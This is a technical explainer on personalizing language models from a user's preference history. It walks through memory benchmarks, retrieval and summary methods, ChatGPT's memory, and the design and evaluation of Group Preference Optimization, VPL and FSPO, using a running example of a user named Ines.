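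*Know Me, Respond to Me* introduced another benchmark, PersonaMem, in which a model picks the right reply out of four for a simulated user whose preferences change. The best of 15 models, which included GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, got 52% right with 128,000 tokens of history, compared with 25% for guessing. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 74% when the user had last mentioned the relevant preference one session earlier and 35% at ten sessions. It rose to 60% at 17 sessions and fell to 37% at 20, so models did worse in the middle of the history, but the pattern was not smooth. Models were much better at recalling why a preference had changed (72%) than at suggesting something new that suited the user (18%, below chance).

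Later systems have scored higher than that 52%. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) reports 69.2% for its own memory system and 65.3% for an earlier one, A-MEM. These scores are only loosely comparable with the 52%, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet without a memory system scored 40% in this paper and only 26% in the original, so the test conditions must have differed. Memory systems also don't always help, since another one, Zep, scored 39.1%, slightly below Claude alone.

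These scores may also overstate the models' ability. Guo and colleagues suspect that models often pick the right option in a multiple-choice test because it stands out from the wrong ones.

*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the successor benchmark, used simulated users who revealed most of their preferences in passing, for example in an email they wanted polished. OpenAI's models of the time, including GPT-5, scored 37% to 48%. Cutting the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens by removing irrelevant material made no significant difference, so the difficulty lay in working out what the clues meant. This seems to conflict with the results of Guo and colleagues. The difference may be that the irrelevant material here was programming and mathematics problems, which are easy to tell apart from conversation about someone's life. The models did worst, at 17.5%, when they had to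 separate the user's preferences from somebody else's. Ines would have this problem whenever she pasted in a client's email.

*PRAGMA* reports the most recent of these results and tests models on giving advice rather than on recall. Each of its 100 simulated users has about 42 conversations, of which 30 are irrelevant, and the evidence needed for a question spans 283 days on average. Each user asks four kinds of question. Some depend on particular past events and others on how the user has changed, and half rest on a mistaken assumption or a plan that conflicts with the history. An LLM judge decided whether each answer fitted the history.

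| What the model reads besides the question | GPT-5-mini | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, about 160,000 tokens | 39.3% | 71.8% |
| Five conversations retrieved by similarity | 49.5% | 82.3% |
| Exactly the conversations that contain the evidence | 51.5% | 74.0% |
| A summary of that evidence | 69.3% | 90.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the full history than GPT-5-mini did with a ready-made summary of the evidence. A developer who has seen these problems only in weaker models will therefore overestimate them. But even Claude scored about ten points higher when given five conversations instead of 42. It did worse with exactly the right conversations, for reasons that are unclear. Each figure comes from a single run.

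The summary row is probably too favourable. Whoever wrote those summaries knew the question in advance, which a real memory system can't do, and the judge used the same summaries to grade the answers.

Questions with a mistaken assumption were the hardest. In one, a shopkeeper asks what to do now that a grant has paid for repairs, but the history shows only that the shopkeeper applied for the grant. With GPT-5-mini, no retrieval or memory system in the main test answered more than 8% of these questions correctly, because the model accepted the user's assumption. Telling the model that the user might be wrong raised this to between 60% and 80%. An assistant that remembers Ines's tax appeal should have that instruction in its prompt.

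All of these benchmarks use simulated users and mostly concern facts and lifestyle preferences surrounded by irrelevant text. In Ines's history, by contrast, nearly every comparison is weak evidence of her taste. Missing a few would therefore matter less, but the model has to combine many of them.

### Keeping only the recent items

The simplest remedy is to keep the latest comparisons and drop the rest. Ines's last 20 take 14,000 tokens. This works well if her taste has changed, because the outdated choices disappear without anyone having to identify them. Such changes are difficult to handle, so *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) presents a benchmark for them, with simulated conversations over weeks or months in which some information stops being valid.

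Keeping only the most recent comparisons loses information about anything Ines hasn't done lately. If she has spent a month on VAT returns, her last 20 comparisons may all be about deadlines, and the prompt won't show that she wants longer answers about appeals. Removing the oldest comparison each time a new one arrives also changes the start of the prompt, which prevents prefix caching. A developer can avoid most of these cache misses by removing old comparisons in blocks.

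### Retrieving similar items

*Retrieval* picks the items that seem most relevant to the current request, whatever their age. With Ines's question about deducting a home office, it works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each of her 200 comparisons into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system does this once and stores the results.
2. The same model turns her new question into a vector $q$.
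3. The system scores each stored vector $h_i$ by the cosine of the angle between it and $q$:

$$\text{sim}(q, h_i) = \frac{q \cdot h_i}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert h_i \rVert}$$

4. The five highest-scoring comparisons go into the prompt, with both responses and her choice. They take 3,500 tokens, or 2.5% of the history.

This already worked for models with small windows, as in the survey experiment where eight similar past opinions predicted answers better than demographics did. It is still useful with larger windows. In tests by Guo and colleagues, a simple reminder helped GPT-5 about as much as retrieval did at 142,000 tokens, but retrieval helped most at 247,000.

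Retrieval discards whatever isn't similar to the request, and similarity depends mostly on subject. If Ines asks for help with a letter of condolence, none of her tax questions will resemble it, even though they contain everything the system knows about her taste. *PGMem* (2026) attributes the failures of competing systems to this problem and links stored facts about a user to the conversations that support them, so that the search can follow those links. On PersonaMem with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, PGMem's accuracy rose slightly, from 45.5% to 46.4%, as the history grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, while every other method got worse. A simpler fix is to include a short persona in every prompt to cover general tastes and retrieve comparisons for the subject of the request.

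How much to retrieve depends on the question. On *PRAGMA*'s questions about how a user had changed, similarity search found 62% of the relevant conversations on average but never all of them, largely because the system fetched only five conversations and these questions drew on an average of 6.7. Retrieving whole conversations also worked better on these questions than retrieving single turns, by 73% to 53% with GPT-5-mini.

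### Writing a summary

A summary can draw on the whole history and still be short. The personas in the previous section are such summaries, written by models not specially trained to write them. A developer can also train a model for this by rewarding summaries that prove useful.

Jiang and colleagues did this for conversations. Their system cuts the history into chunks $C_1, \dots, C_T$ of up to 5,000 tokens and updates a written memory $M$ after each one:

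$$M_i = f_\theta(C_i, M_{i-1}), \qquad \hat{y} = f_\theta(M_T, q)$$

The model $f_\theta$ reads one chunk and the previous memory, then writes a new memory of at most 2,048 tokens. Ines's history would take 28 of these updates. After the last chunk, the same model answers the question $q$ from the memory alone. If the answer is good, reinforcement learning assigns a reward to every memory update that led to it. The model isn't given the question while it writes the memory, so it has to learn what tends to matter later.

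| Model and input | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, full history of 32,000 tokens | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained, full history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained, memory of about 2,000 tokens | 55.2% | 60.7% |

The second and third rows are the fair comparison, because GPT-5-Chat had no training on this kind of data. The memory worked at least as well as the full history and was a sixteenth as long. The multiple-choice figures are more reliable than those for written answers, because GPT-5-Chat both supplied some of the training rewards for written answers and judged them. The system must still read the entire history once to write the memory, so the memory saves computation only if the user returns.

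*Preference Learning Using Summarization* (PLUS), which Nam and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, applies this idea to preference prediction. One model summarizes the user's history, and a reward model uses the summary to predict which of two responses the user preferred. The summarizer is rewarded when the prediction is right, so a specific detail such as "rejects answers without a source" can earn more than a description that would suit almost anyone. The two models train together, so the summarizer learns which details improve the predictions while the reward model learns to use them.

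Summaries lose details, and a detail the model drops in one update can't return in a later one unless the user repeats it. Yu and colleagues measured such losses by tracking pieces of evidence through three memory systems. Some of their questions involved a plan that conflicted with how the user had changed. On these questions, A-MEM, which stores the original text, kept 99% of the evidence and retrieved 49% of what it kept, and the answers reflected 63% of what it retrieved. Mem0, which rewrites conversations into short statements, kept 78% and retrieved 20% of that, but the answers reflected 81% of what it retrieved. Overall, about 31% of the evidence reached the answer with A-MEM and 13% with Mem0. Short statements are easier for a model to use, but here Mem0 lost too much evidence before the model could use it. A developer who has the storage should therefore keep the original comparisons,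 even if the model normally reads a summary.

### Compressing examples into vectors

A system can also replace the text of each example with a vector that the model reads directly, as Group Preference Optimization does with one vector per example. Ines's history would then take 200 positions in the input instead of 140,000. Retrieval also uses vectors, but only to find text that the model then reads in full. *ElasticMem* (2026) encodes chunks of conversation once and keeps the results in a fixed store, while *MemFold* (2026) trains a model to produce a compact "soft memory". The evidence for *MemFold*'s approach needs care because the shorter of its two PersonaMem tests has only 50 questions, which gives a standard error of about 7 points for accuracies near 50%.

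Compressing the history into vectors loses its exact wording, and it is hard to check what else is lost. If the encoder mainly captures topic, the vectors may record that Ines asked about VAT but not that she chose the shorter answer. She can't read or correct the vectors, and a developer who switches models usually has to compute or train them again. A LoRA adapter takes the history out of the prompt altogether.

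### How ChatGPT's memory does it

ChatGPT has moved from stored notes to a summary that a background process maintains. OpenAI's announcement *Dreaming* describes three stages. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved short notes during a conversation, usually when the user asked it to remember something. These notes missed whatever the user didn't flag, and they went out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added a process called "dreaming", which reviews past chats in the background and selects what to remember. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the third version began to reach paying users in the US in June 2026, with free users to follow within weeks.

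The new version revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, so that ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants there. Users can see the main points of what ChatGPT has remembered on a summary page, correct them, and say which topics it should bring up and when. Cost delayed the release to free users until OpenAI cut the computation the new version needs for them to about a fifth.

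OpenAI evaluates the memory on whether ChatGPT recalls useful facts, follows preferences and stays current. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that explicit memory improved recall but did not guarantee responses that better fitted users' preferences. The announcement describes learning from what people write in their chats but doesn't mention learning from their choices between answers. Ines has never stated her taste in a chat, so this kind of memory could miss it unless she adds it to the summary herself.

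## Group Preference Optimization step by step

A language model can have the right evidence in its prompt and still predict a person poorly. In the digital-twin studies, a simple regression trained on other participants' answers made better predictions from the same records. Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which Zhao and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, also learns from other people, but it finishes training before the new user arrives. It leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small second model. This model reads a few answers, each with a score for how much a group liked it, and predicts the group's scores for other answers. A "group" can be a country, a demographic group or one person.

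### Turning answers into vectors

Suppose Ines gave the two-line answer about her VAT return a score of 1 and the six-paragraph answer a score of 0. The small model doesn't read the text of either. Instead, the language model reads the prompt $q$ and one response $r$ together and produces a vector for every token, and GPO takes the average of those vectors:

$$x = \pi_{\text{emb}}(q, r)$$

With Alpaca-7B, one of the two language models in the paper, $x$ has 4,096 numbers however long the text was.

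Zhao and colleagues compared the plain average of the token vectors with two alternatives on US survey data, using a score on which 1 is a perfect prediction. The average scored 0.946, the last token's vector alone scored 0.903, and the last token's vector joined to the average scored 0.942. The difference between 0.946 and 0.942 is too small to show which of those two is better.

Averaging the token vectors suits survey options, which are all short, but it may suit Ines less well. Length is one of the two things she cares about, and dividing by the number of tokens removes the most direct sign of it, though the vectors may still contain some information about length.

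In a survey, each answer option counts as a response. A question with four options gives four vectors, and each vector's score $y$ is the share of the group that chose that option. For a single respondent, the chosen option scores 1 and the others 0. All groups answer the same questions, so the language model computes the vectors once, and only the scores differ between groups.

### Training across groups

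One round of training works as follows:

1. The procedure picks a training group at random, say Japan, with $n$ scored examples.
2. It draws a number $m$ and randomly assigns $m$ examples to the *context*, which the small model reads with their scores. The rest become *targets*, whose scores it hides. The published algorithm draws $m$ from 1 to $n-1$, while the experiments used 10 to 100. All options of a survey question go to the same side, since the shares of three options would otherwise give away the fourth.
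3. The small model predicts a score for each target. For surveys, a softmax function turns the predictions for each question into shares that add up to 1.
4. The procedure adjusts the small model's weights to make the true scores more probable. The language model's weights don't change.

In symbols, training maximizes

$$\underset{g,\,m}{\text{average}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{targets}} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x_j, C)$$

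where $\theta$ is the small model's weights, $C$ is the context with its $m$ scored examples, and the average runs over random groups $g$ and context sizes $m$. If $p_\theta$ is a normal distribution of fixed width around the predicted score, this amounts to minimizing the squared error.

Each round trains the model on the same kind of problem it will face with a new user. The weights gradually come to reflect which tastes go together across groups, such as which answers to one question tend to accompany which answers to another. Adapting to Ines then takes no further training, because her scored examples go into the context and the model predicts her other scores. Random splitting also turns one group's data into many training problems, and varying $m$ prepares the model for both short and long histories.

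The sum in the formula assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that, given the context, knowing one target's score doesn't help predict another's. This isn't quite true. Suppose Ines's history leaves it unclear whether she cares about links. If she does, she will like two drafts with links more than predicted, so her score for one would help predict her score for the other. GPO leaves this out and predicts each draft separately. That does little harm when ranking drafts, which requires only each draft's expected score. Zhao and colleagues tried versions that model the dependence and saw no noticeable improvement.

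### Inside the small transformer

The small model is a transformer with six layers, four attention heads and feed-forward layers 128 units wide. It differs from an ordinary transformer in three ways.

An ordinary transformer adds a position code to every token because word order matters in a sentence. A set of past choices has no order, so GPO leaves the codes out, and shuffling the context doesn't change the predictions. However, the model also can't distinguish Ines's newest choice from her oldest. If her taste changed, the predictions would adjust only as new examples came to outnumber old ones, unless the developer removed old examples or added their dates.

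GPO's transformer has no position codes, so it couldn't match scores to answers if they were separate tokens. GPO therefore joins each vector and its score into one token, $(x_i, y_i)$. A target's score is unknown, so its token has a 0 in place of the score, $(x_i, 0)$.

The third change is to the *attention mask*, which determines which tokens each token can draw information from. Take three answers that Ines has scored (tokens 1, 2 and 3) and two new drafts (tokens 4 and 5):

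- Tokens 1, 2 and 3 each draw on tokens 1, 2 and 3.
- Token 4 draws on tokens 1, 2 and 3, but not on token 5.
- Token 5 draws on tokens 1, 2 and 3, but not on token 4.

Through attention, all five tokens receive information from the first three tokens and none from the last two. A draft's own vector still reaches the output because every transformer layer adds its input to its result.

With this mask, a draft's score doesn't depend on which other drafts are in the input, and reordering the drafts only reorders their scores. The mask also prevents the placeholder 0 from being confused with a real score of 0, because only context tokens pass information to other tokens, and their scores are always real.

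For each draft, attention averages information from the context tokens, using weights that depend on the draft. It can therefore draw mostly on one set of Ines's past answers for a draft about mileage claims and on another for a draft of a condolence letter.

To test GPO's design, Zhao and colleagues compared it with an ordinary transformer that used the same joined tokens but had position codes and let each token draw only on earlier ones. On survey answers from 14 countries, GPO scored 0.798, 0.820 and 0.799 after training on 40%, 60% and 80% of the countries, while the ordinary transformer scored 0.780, 0.782 and 0.772. GPO's changes improved the score by only about 0.02 to 0.04.

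### Neural processes

Nearly all of this comes from *neural processes*, models that learn to predict a whole function from a few of its points. Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, trained such a model with random splits and independent predictions. In one experiment, the function was an image of a handwritten digit, with a pixel's position as input and its brightness as output. The model had to fill in the image from a few pixels. Given only one uninformative pixel, it predicted the average of all the digits.

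In GPO, the function represents a person's taste and maps an answer to a score. By analogy, a new user with almost no history should get predictions close to the average of the training users. That default is reasonable for most people but poor for those with unusual tastes, who need to supply more examples before the predictions fit.

The 2018 model averaged all the known points into one vector, whatever the target was. *Transformer Neural Processes* (Nguyen and Grover, 2022) used attention instead, and introduced the joined tokens, the zero padding and the mask. GPO follows the simplest of its three versions, which predicts targets independently. On one family of simulated curves, that version's log-likelihood was 1.39, compared with 1.63 for a version that predicts targets one at a time and uses each in predicting the next. Predicting targets independently can therefore make the predictions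 worse, although Zhao and colleagues didn't notice this with preferences.

### From scores to answers

GPO predicts scores for existing responses but can't write new ones, so a developer needs another step to turn its scores into an answer for Ines. Zhao and colleagues describe two such steps.

With *re-ranking*, or best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes several drafts, GPO scores them and the assistant shows the best. Ines's history consists of comparisons, which need a slightly different form of GPO. Each context example then contains two responses, and the model learns to predict which one the user prefers. To choose among eight drafts, it judges all

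$$\frac{8 \times 7}{2} = 28$$

pairs, and the draft with the highest win rate goes to Ines. The language model has to write eight answers for each one she reads. Re-ranking also can't improve on the best draft available. If all eight run to a full page, she gets a full page.

With *policy training*, GPO acts as the reward model. The language model writes answers, GPO scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. After training, the model needs to write only one draft. But training only on Ines's predicted scores produces a policy that is personalized only to her. The developer would then be using an in-context predictor to create per-user weights, which require the training and storage that in-context personalization avoids.

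Zhao and colleagues tested neither step. Their experiments end with the predicted survey shares, and the language model writes nothing. The experiments therefore measure how well GPO predicts preferences, but not how much people like the answers of a model that GPO steers.

A different group, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, later tried policy training. In *PluralLLM* (2025), they first retrained the predictor with *federated learning*, in which each country trains on its own data and sends only updated weights to a central server. On the same set of countries, the federated predictor scored about 4% higher on alignment than a centrally trained GPO. It converged in 634 rounds instead of 1,180, but each round contained six local passes instead of one, so it didn't do less training. The useful result is that groups can train a shared predictor without pooling their answers.

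Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, then used these predictors as reward models for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. They combined the rewards from all the countries, so the result was one compromise policy and not a policy per country. For each survey question, the policy had to write out the share that would choose each option. Ordinary fine-tuning left an average distance of 0.10 between its shares and the targets. PPO reduced this to 0.05 or less when the distance itself was the reward. However, the targets were the predictors' own outputs, not the countries' real answers. The experiment shows that PPO can make a model agree with a GPO-style predictor, which is useful only if the predictor is right. (Later work, including *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024), applies neural processes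 to the policy as well as the rewards.)

### The alignment score

To grade predictions for groups, Zhao and colleagues use an *alignment score*. For a question with $N$ ordered options, it is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how many options it has to cross. The final score is an average over questions.

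Take a question with four options, from "very worried" to "not at all worried":

| | Very | Fairly | Not too | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Predicted share | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The prediction has 0.1 too little on the first option and 0.1 too much on the third. Moving 0.1 by two steps corrects it, so $W = 0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The same figure comes from adding up the differences between the running totals:

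$$|0.5 - 0.4| + |0.8 - 0.7| + |0.9 - 0.9| = 0.2$$

The largest possible distance is 3, when everyone is at one end and the prediction puts everyone at the other. The score is therefore $1 - 0.2/3 \approx 0.93$.

That is less impressive than it looks, because predicting 0.25 for every option, which requires no knowledge of the group, has a distance of 0.7 and still scores 0.77. For the same US survey questions, *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) reports an average distance from the real answers of 0.178 for equal shares and 0.031 for a random resample of the real respondents. If the paper normalizes distances in the same way, as the size of the figures suggests, the useful range of the score runs from about 0.82 to 0.97. GPO's scores of 0.920 to 0.946 with Alpaca are between two thirds and five sixths of the way up that range.

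Many of the country questions have options with no natural order, so Zhao and colleagues scored them with a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance. A score of 0.80 for countries therefore can't be compared with 0.93 for US groups.

### The 2023 experiments with groups

The US data came from OpinionQA, the survey collection by Santurkar and colleagues, and covered the same 22 groups and 500 questions they had used. The second dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, provided 2,554 questions for the 14 countries. Zhao and colleagues trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest, with three random seeds. They used two language models, Alpaca-7B and the chat version of Llama-2-13B, both now very old.

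Each method that learned from a test group's answers received as many examples as fitted in the prompt, 15 with Alpaca and 20 with Llama 2.

| Method | How it predicts a group's answers | Result on US groups |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Gives every option the same share | Reference point |
| Unprompted model | Uses the language model's own probabilities for the options | About the same as uniform with Alpaca, lower with Llama 2 |
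| Steered model | Describes the group in the prompt, using the best of three formats | Better than unprompted |
| Few-shot prompt | Puts the group's example answers in the prompt | Worse than unprompted |
| Reward model per group | Trains a scoring model on the examples | Worse than fine-tuning per group |
| Fine-tuning per group | Trains a LoRA adapter on the examples | Better than prompting |
| In-context fine-tuning | Trains the language model across groups to use examples in its prompt | Second |
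| GPO | Trains a small model across groups to use examples | First |

Averaged over both language models and all three splits, GPO scored 7.1% higher on the US groups than in-context fine-tuning, the second-best method. If that gain is relative, GPO's score of about 0.93 would put in-context fine-tuning at about 0.87, and GPO would have roughly halved the gap to a perfect score of 1. On the countries, GPO scored 8.4% higher than the second-best method.

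In-context fine-tuning is the most informative comparison because, like GPO, it trains across groups and gives the model examples from the new group. But it has to update a model with billions of parameters and read the examples as text. On the country data, it took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO, and it ranked second with Llama 2 and third with Alpaca.

GPO also needed fewer examples. For Nigeria, with Llama 2, its score was already rising with fewer than ten. Per-group fine-tuning and per-group reward models improved slowly with more examples. The few-shot prompt levelled off, and its results varied more.

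The few-shot prompt gave the model real answers from the US groups, but surprisingly it did worse than a prompt with no information about the group. Zhao and colleagues suspect that lists of questions with percentages are too different from the models' training text. Suh and colleagues used a different prompt format and similarly found that, on OpinionQA, all four models they tested, including Llama-3-70B, did worse with five example distributions than with the best description of the group alone. Yet past opinions did help text-davinci-003 predict individuals' answers in the earlier experiment by Hwang and colleagues. Perhaps a language model can use one person's choices more easily than a group's percentages.

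The measurement also put the prompted models at a disadvantage, because Zhao and colleagues read the models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer options. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared this with asking a model to write out the percentages. On its error measure, equal shares for every option scored 0.363. GPT-4's error was 0.550 with predictions read from its probabilities, worse than equal shares, but 0.229 when it wrote the percentages. GPO's lead over prompting therefore partly reflects a poor way of getting predictions from the prompted models. Its lead over in-context fine-tuning is more trustworthy, because that method trains the same probabilities that the test uses.

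Training used 80% of the groups, which left only four or five US groups and about three countries for testing. The US groups also overlap, because the same respondent can count as a woman, a Democrat and a Southerner. A "new" group may therefore include many people whose answers already contributed to the training data.

When Zhao and colleagues added a vector describing the group to every example, GPO's scores fell from 0.920 to 0.900, from 0.926 to 0.916 and from 0.946 to 0.926 in the three splits. They suggest that GPO, unlike a language model, has no general knowledge of what "Hindu" or "Republican" means, so it can't use a label that wasn't in its training data. Starting from a pretrained language model might supply that knowledge, but they left this for later work.

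### The experiment with individuals

The smaller experiment with individuals matters more to a developer who wants to personalize an assistant. OpinionQA contains surveys on 15 topics. Zhao and colleagues took 100 people from each survey and 30 answers from each person, using 12 answers as context and the other 18 as the test. They trained GPO and in-context fine-tuning on 40% of the people and tested them on the remaining 60%, using Alpaca throughout. Each person had picked one option per question, so they measured how often the option with the highest predicted score matched that choice.

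GPO was more accurate than every other method across the 15 topics, but Zhao and colleagues tested per-person fine-tuning and per-person reward models on only one of them, guns, because training separate models for about a thousand people would have taken too much computation. On the other 14 topics, GPO was compared only with shared models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that separate training takes a lot of computation, but it provides little evidence that separate training is less accurate than GPO.

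Even on guns, the comparison favored GPO because it had learned from other people's answers to the same questions, whereas each per-person model started from plain Alpaca and had only 12 answers to learn from. A fairer test would first fine-tune Alpaca on the training group's answers and then train an adapter for each new person. This experiment can't show whether GPO's advantage comes from reading the examples in context, from having other people's data, or from both.

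The accuracy charts use random guessing as the baseline, rather than always giving the most common answer to each question. In the General Social Survey results described earlier, always giving the most common answer was 24 points more accurate than guessing. GPO could learn the common answers from the people it was trained on, so part of its margin over guessing may not come from personalization.

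### Shared questions and fixed options

The same doubt applies to the groups. GPO was trained on other groups' answers to the questions on which it was later tested, so it could start from a typical answer and adjust it. None of the baselines predicts the training groups' average answer.

One example in the paper gives enough detail to try this. Zhao and colleagues show the real and predicted answers of six groups to a question about how worried they are about climate change. These are the percentages who were "very worried":

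| Group | Real answer | GPO | Alpaca, told the group | Llama 2, told the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 45.4 | 44.7 | 41.0 | 39.4 |
| Less than high school | 39.9 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 3.0 |
| Hindus | 65.5 | 77.1 | 35.2 | 42.5 |
| Jews | 48.0 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 38.6 |
| Liberals | 68.6 | 50.3 | 40.9 | 31.7 |
| Asians | 55.4 | 52.3 | 36.2 | 94.8 |

GPO clearly does better than the steered models, and it moves the figure for Hindus in the right direction, upward. Over all four options, its alignment score averages 0.93 for these groups, while giving each option an equal share would score 0.74. But predicting each group's answers by averaging those of the other five groups gives a score of 0.92. That average is closer than GPO for Jews, liberals and Asians, and GPO is closer for the other three. A single question, chosen as an illustration, can't establish how much GPO learned about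 each group, but it does show that the missing baseline could be strong.

Suh and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the training data contains no group's answers to the test questions. They fine-tuned language models on 3,229 other survey questions and then predicted how groups answered the OpinionQA questions. The average distance was 0.094 to 0.106, depending on the model. GPO's scores with Alpaca correspond to smaller distances, 0.054 to 0.080, but GPO had 15 answers from each new group as well as other groups' answers to the test questions. Unlike GPO, Suh and colleagues' models can make predictions for a group that has not answered any questions.

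Zhao and colleagues acknowledge several of GPO's limits. The surveys were all in English and may not represent the groups well. Following a group's preferences could make a model less helpful or more harmful, and the technique could help somebody tailor persuasion to a particular audience. They also list the multiple-choice format, which is the most serious limit for an assistant. Every survey respondent sees the same handful of options, each a few words long. Ines asks her own questions and receives long answers that nobody else has rated, so GPO would have no typical score to start from and would have to predict what she likes from the averaged vectors alone. The survey experiments don't test whether it can. When Wang and colleagues later ran it on comparisons between written answers, it scored only about 50% to 55%.

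## Later models trained to read a preference history

In Group Preference Optimization, the language model only turns answers into averaged vectors, and a small separate model does the predicting. Later methods kept the training scheme, in which a model sees some of a user's choices and predicts the rest, but the language model itself gradually took over reading the history. Each method turns Ines's comparisons into a single vector, a set of multipliers for the model's weights, or a written persona. Developers train everything else once for all users.

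### One vector per user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, condense a user's comparisons into one vector and give it to a shared reward model. For Ines, variational preference learning (VPL) works like this:

1. A language model turns each response in her history, together with its prompt, into a vector.
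2. A small encoder combines the two vectors of each comparison with the label, then combines the comparisons with one another through attention.
3. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over a user vector $z$. A wide distribution means that her comparisons leave her taste uncertain.
4. The reward model reads $z$ alongside a new response and returns a score.

Only $z$ comes from Ines's history. The encoder and the reward model are the same for everybody, and training them maximizes the average of

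$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z) - r(x,y^-,z)\big) \;-\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid H_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution for user $u$ and $p$ is a fixed distribution shared by all users. The first term is the Bradley-Terry formula with $z$ added. The second measures how far the user's distribution is from the shared one, so the encoder pays a price for every detail it records about Ines and should record only those that improve the predictions.

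The main language test had two kinds of simulated user, one who always preferred the more helpful answer and one who always preferred the more honest one. Poddar and colleagues removed the comparisons on which the two agreed, so a reward model without user information could do no better than chance. It scored about 50%, while VPL scored 75% with GPT-2 and 76% with Llama 2 7B. With four kinds of user, VPL's lead was smaller, 61% to 53%.

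They also flipped some of the labels in the histories at test time. VPL still did better than the ordinary reward model with 25% of labels flipped, and longer histories made it more robust. At 50%, when the labels carry no information, it did no better than the ordinary model. The content of the comparisons therefore didn't help VPL without information about which answers the users had chosen.

The language experiments only tested how well the models predict choices. To train a policy for all users, a developer also has to handle rewards whose scales differ widely between users. Poddar and colleagues replaced each raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. They tested this only on simulated robots.

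*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* computes the user vector more simply, in the manner of the neural processes from which GPO took its design:

$$z_u = h_2\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_1(y_i^+, y_i^-)\right)$$

The network $h_1$ encodes each comparison, and $h_2$ turns the average of these encodings into $z_u$. The formula works for any number of comparisons $n$, including the few a new user has. In a toy test with two kinds of user who chose between numbers, accuracy rose from 75% with no comparisons to 88% with three and 97% with ten.

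A second version also personalizes the policy. A *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs settings for another network, reads the comparisons and computes multipliers for the language model's weights. Ines would get her own weights without a separate training run. The researchers tested it with gemma-2b, a small model, on simulated users who preferred either helpfulness or honesty. The policy adapted to both groups as the number of comparisons grew. In the same test, the reward model with ten comparisons nearly matched reward models trained separately for each group.

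### Which comparisons identify a user

Those results depend on comparisons that separate the two groups. Suppose Ines belongs to one of two equally common types of user, who disagree on a share $c$ of comparisons and always choose consistently. A single comparison on which they disagree reveals her type, and any other leaves it a coin toss. After $n$ random comparisons, the chance of getting her type wrong is

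$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)^n$$

If two equally common types of user disagree on a quarter of comparisons, the chance of guessing a user's type wrong is 37.5% after one comparison and about 3% after ten. Real users are inconsistent and don't come in two types, so a model needs more comparisons from them.

It also matters how often user groups disagree in the training data. In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, a reward model did significantly worse when the groups disagreed on half the training comparisons than when they disagreed on three quarters or all of them. Helpful answers tend to be honest too, so users who value helpfulness and users who value honesty may often choose the same answer, and ordinary preference data may teach a model little about how they differ.

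A developer can choose informative questions instead of waiting for them to come up. VPL's encoder estimates its own uncertainty, so the system can show Ines the pairs whose answers should reduce that uncertainty most. On simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

### FSPO: the language model reads the comparisons

Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) does without a user vector. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, put a user's comparisons into the prompt as text and trained the language model itself, Llama 3.2 3B, to write answers that fit them. Each round of training has three steps:

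1. The procedure picks a synthetic user and draws a few of that user's comparisons at random, four or eight in the main experiments.
2. It draws another comparison from the same user and places the first ones before its prompt.
3. It adjusts the weights so that the preferred response becomes more probable, relative to the rejected one, when the model reads that history.

The first pass over the data simply raises the probability of preferred responses. The second uses a preference loss. Singh and colleagues tried DPO and a relative of it called IPO, which did slightly better. With the history $H_u$ in the prompt, IPO minimizes the average of

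$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, H_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, H_u)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, H_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x, H_u)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap of $1/(2\beta)$. With the recommended $\beta$ of 0.005, that gap is 100, summed over all the tokens of both responses.

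After training, all users share the same weights, and adapting the model to a new user takes only a prompt. If the prompt puts eight of Ines's comparisons before her question about the home office, the model can write the short answer with a link directly, whereas GPO would have to choose among finished drafts.

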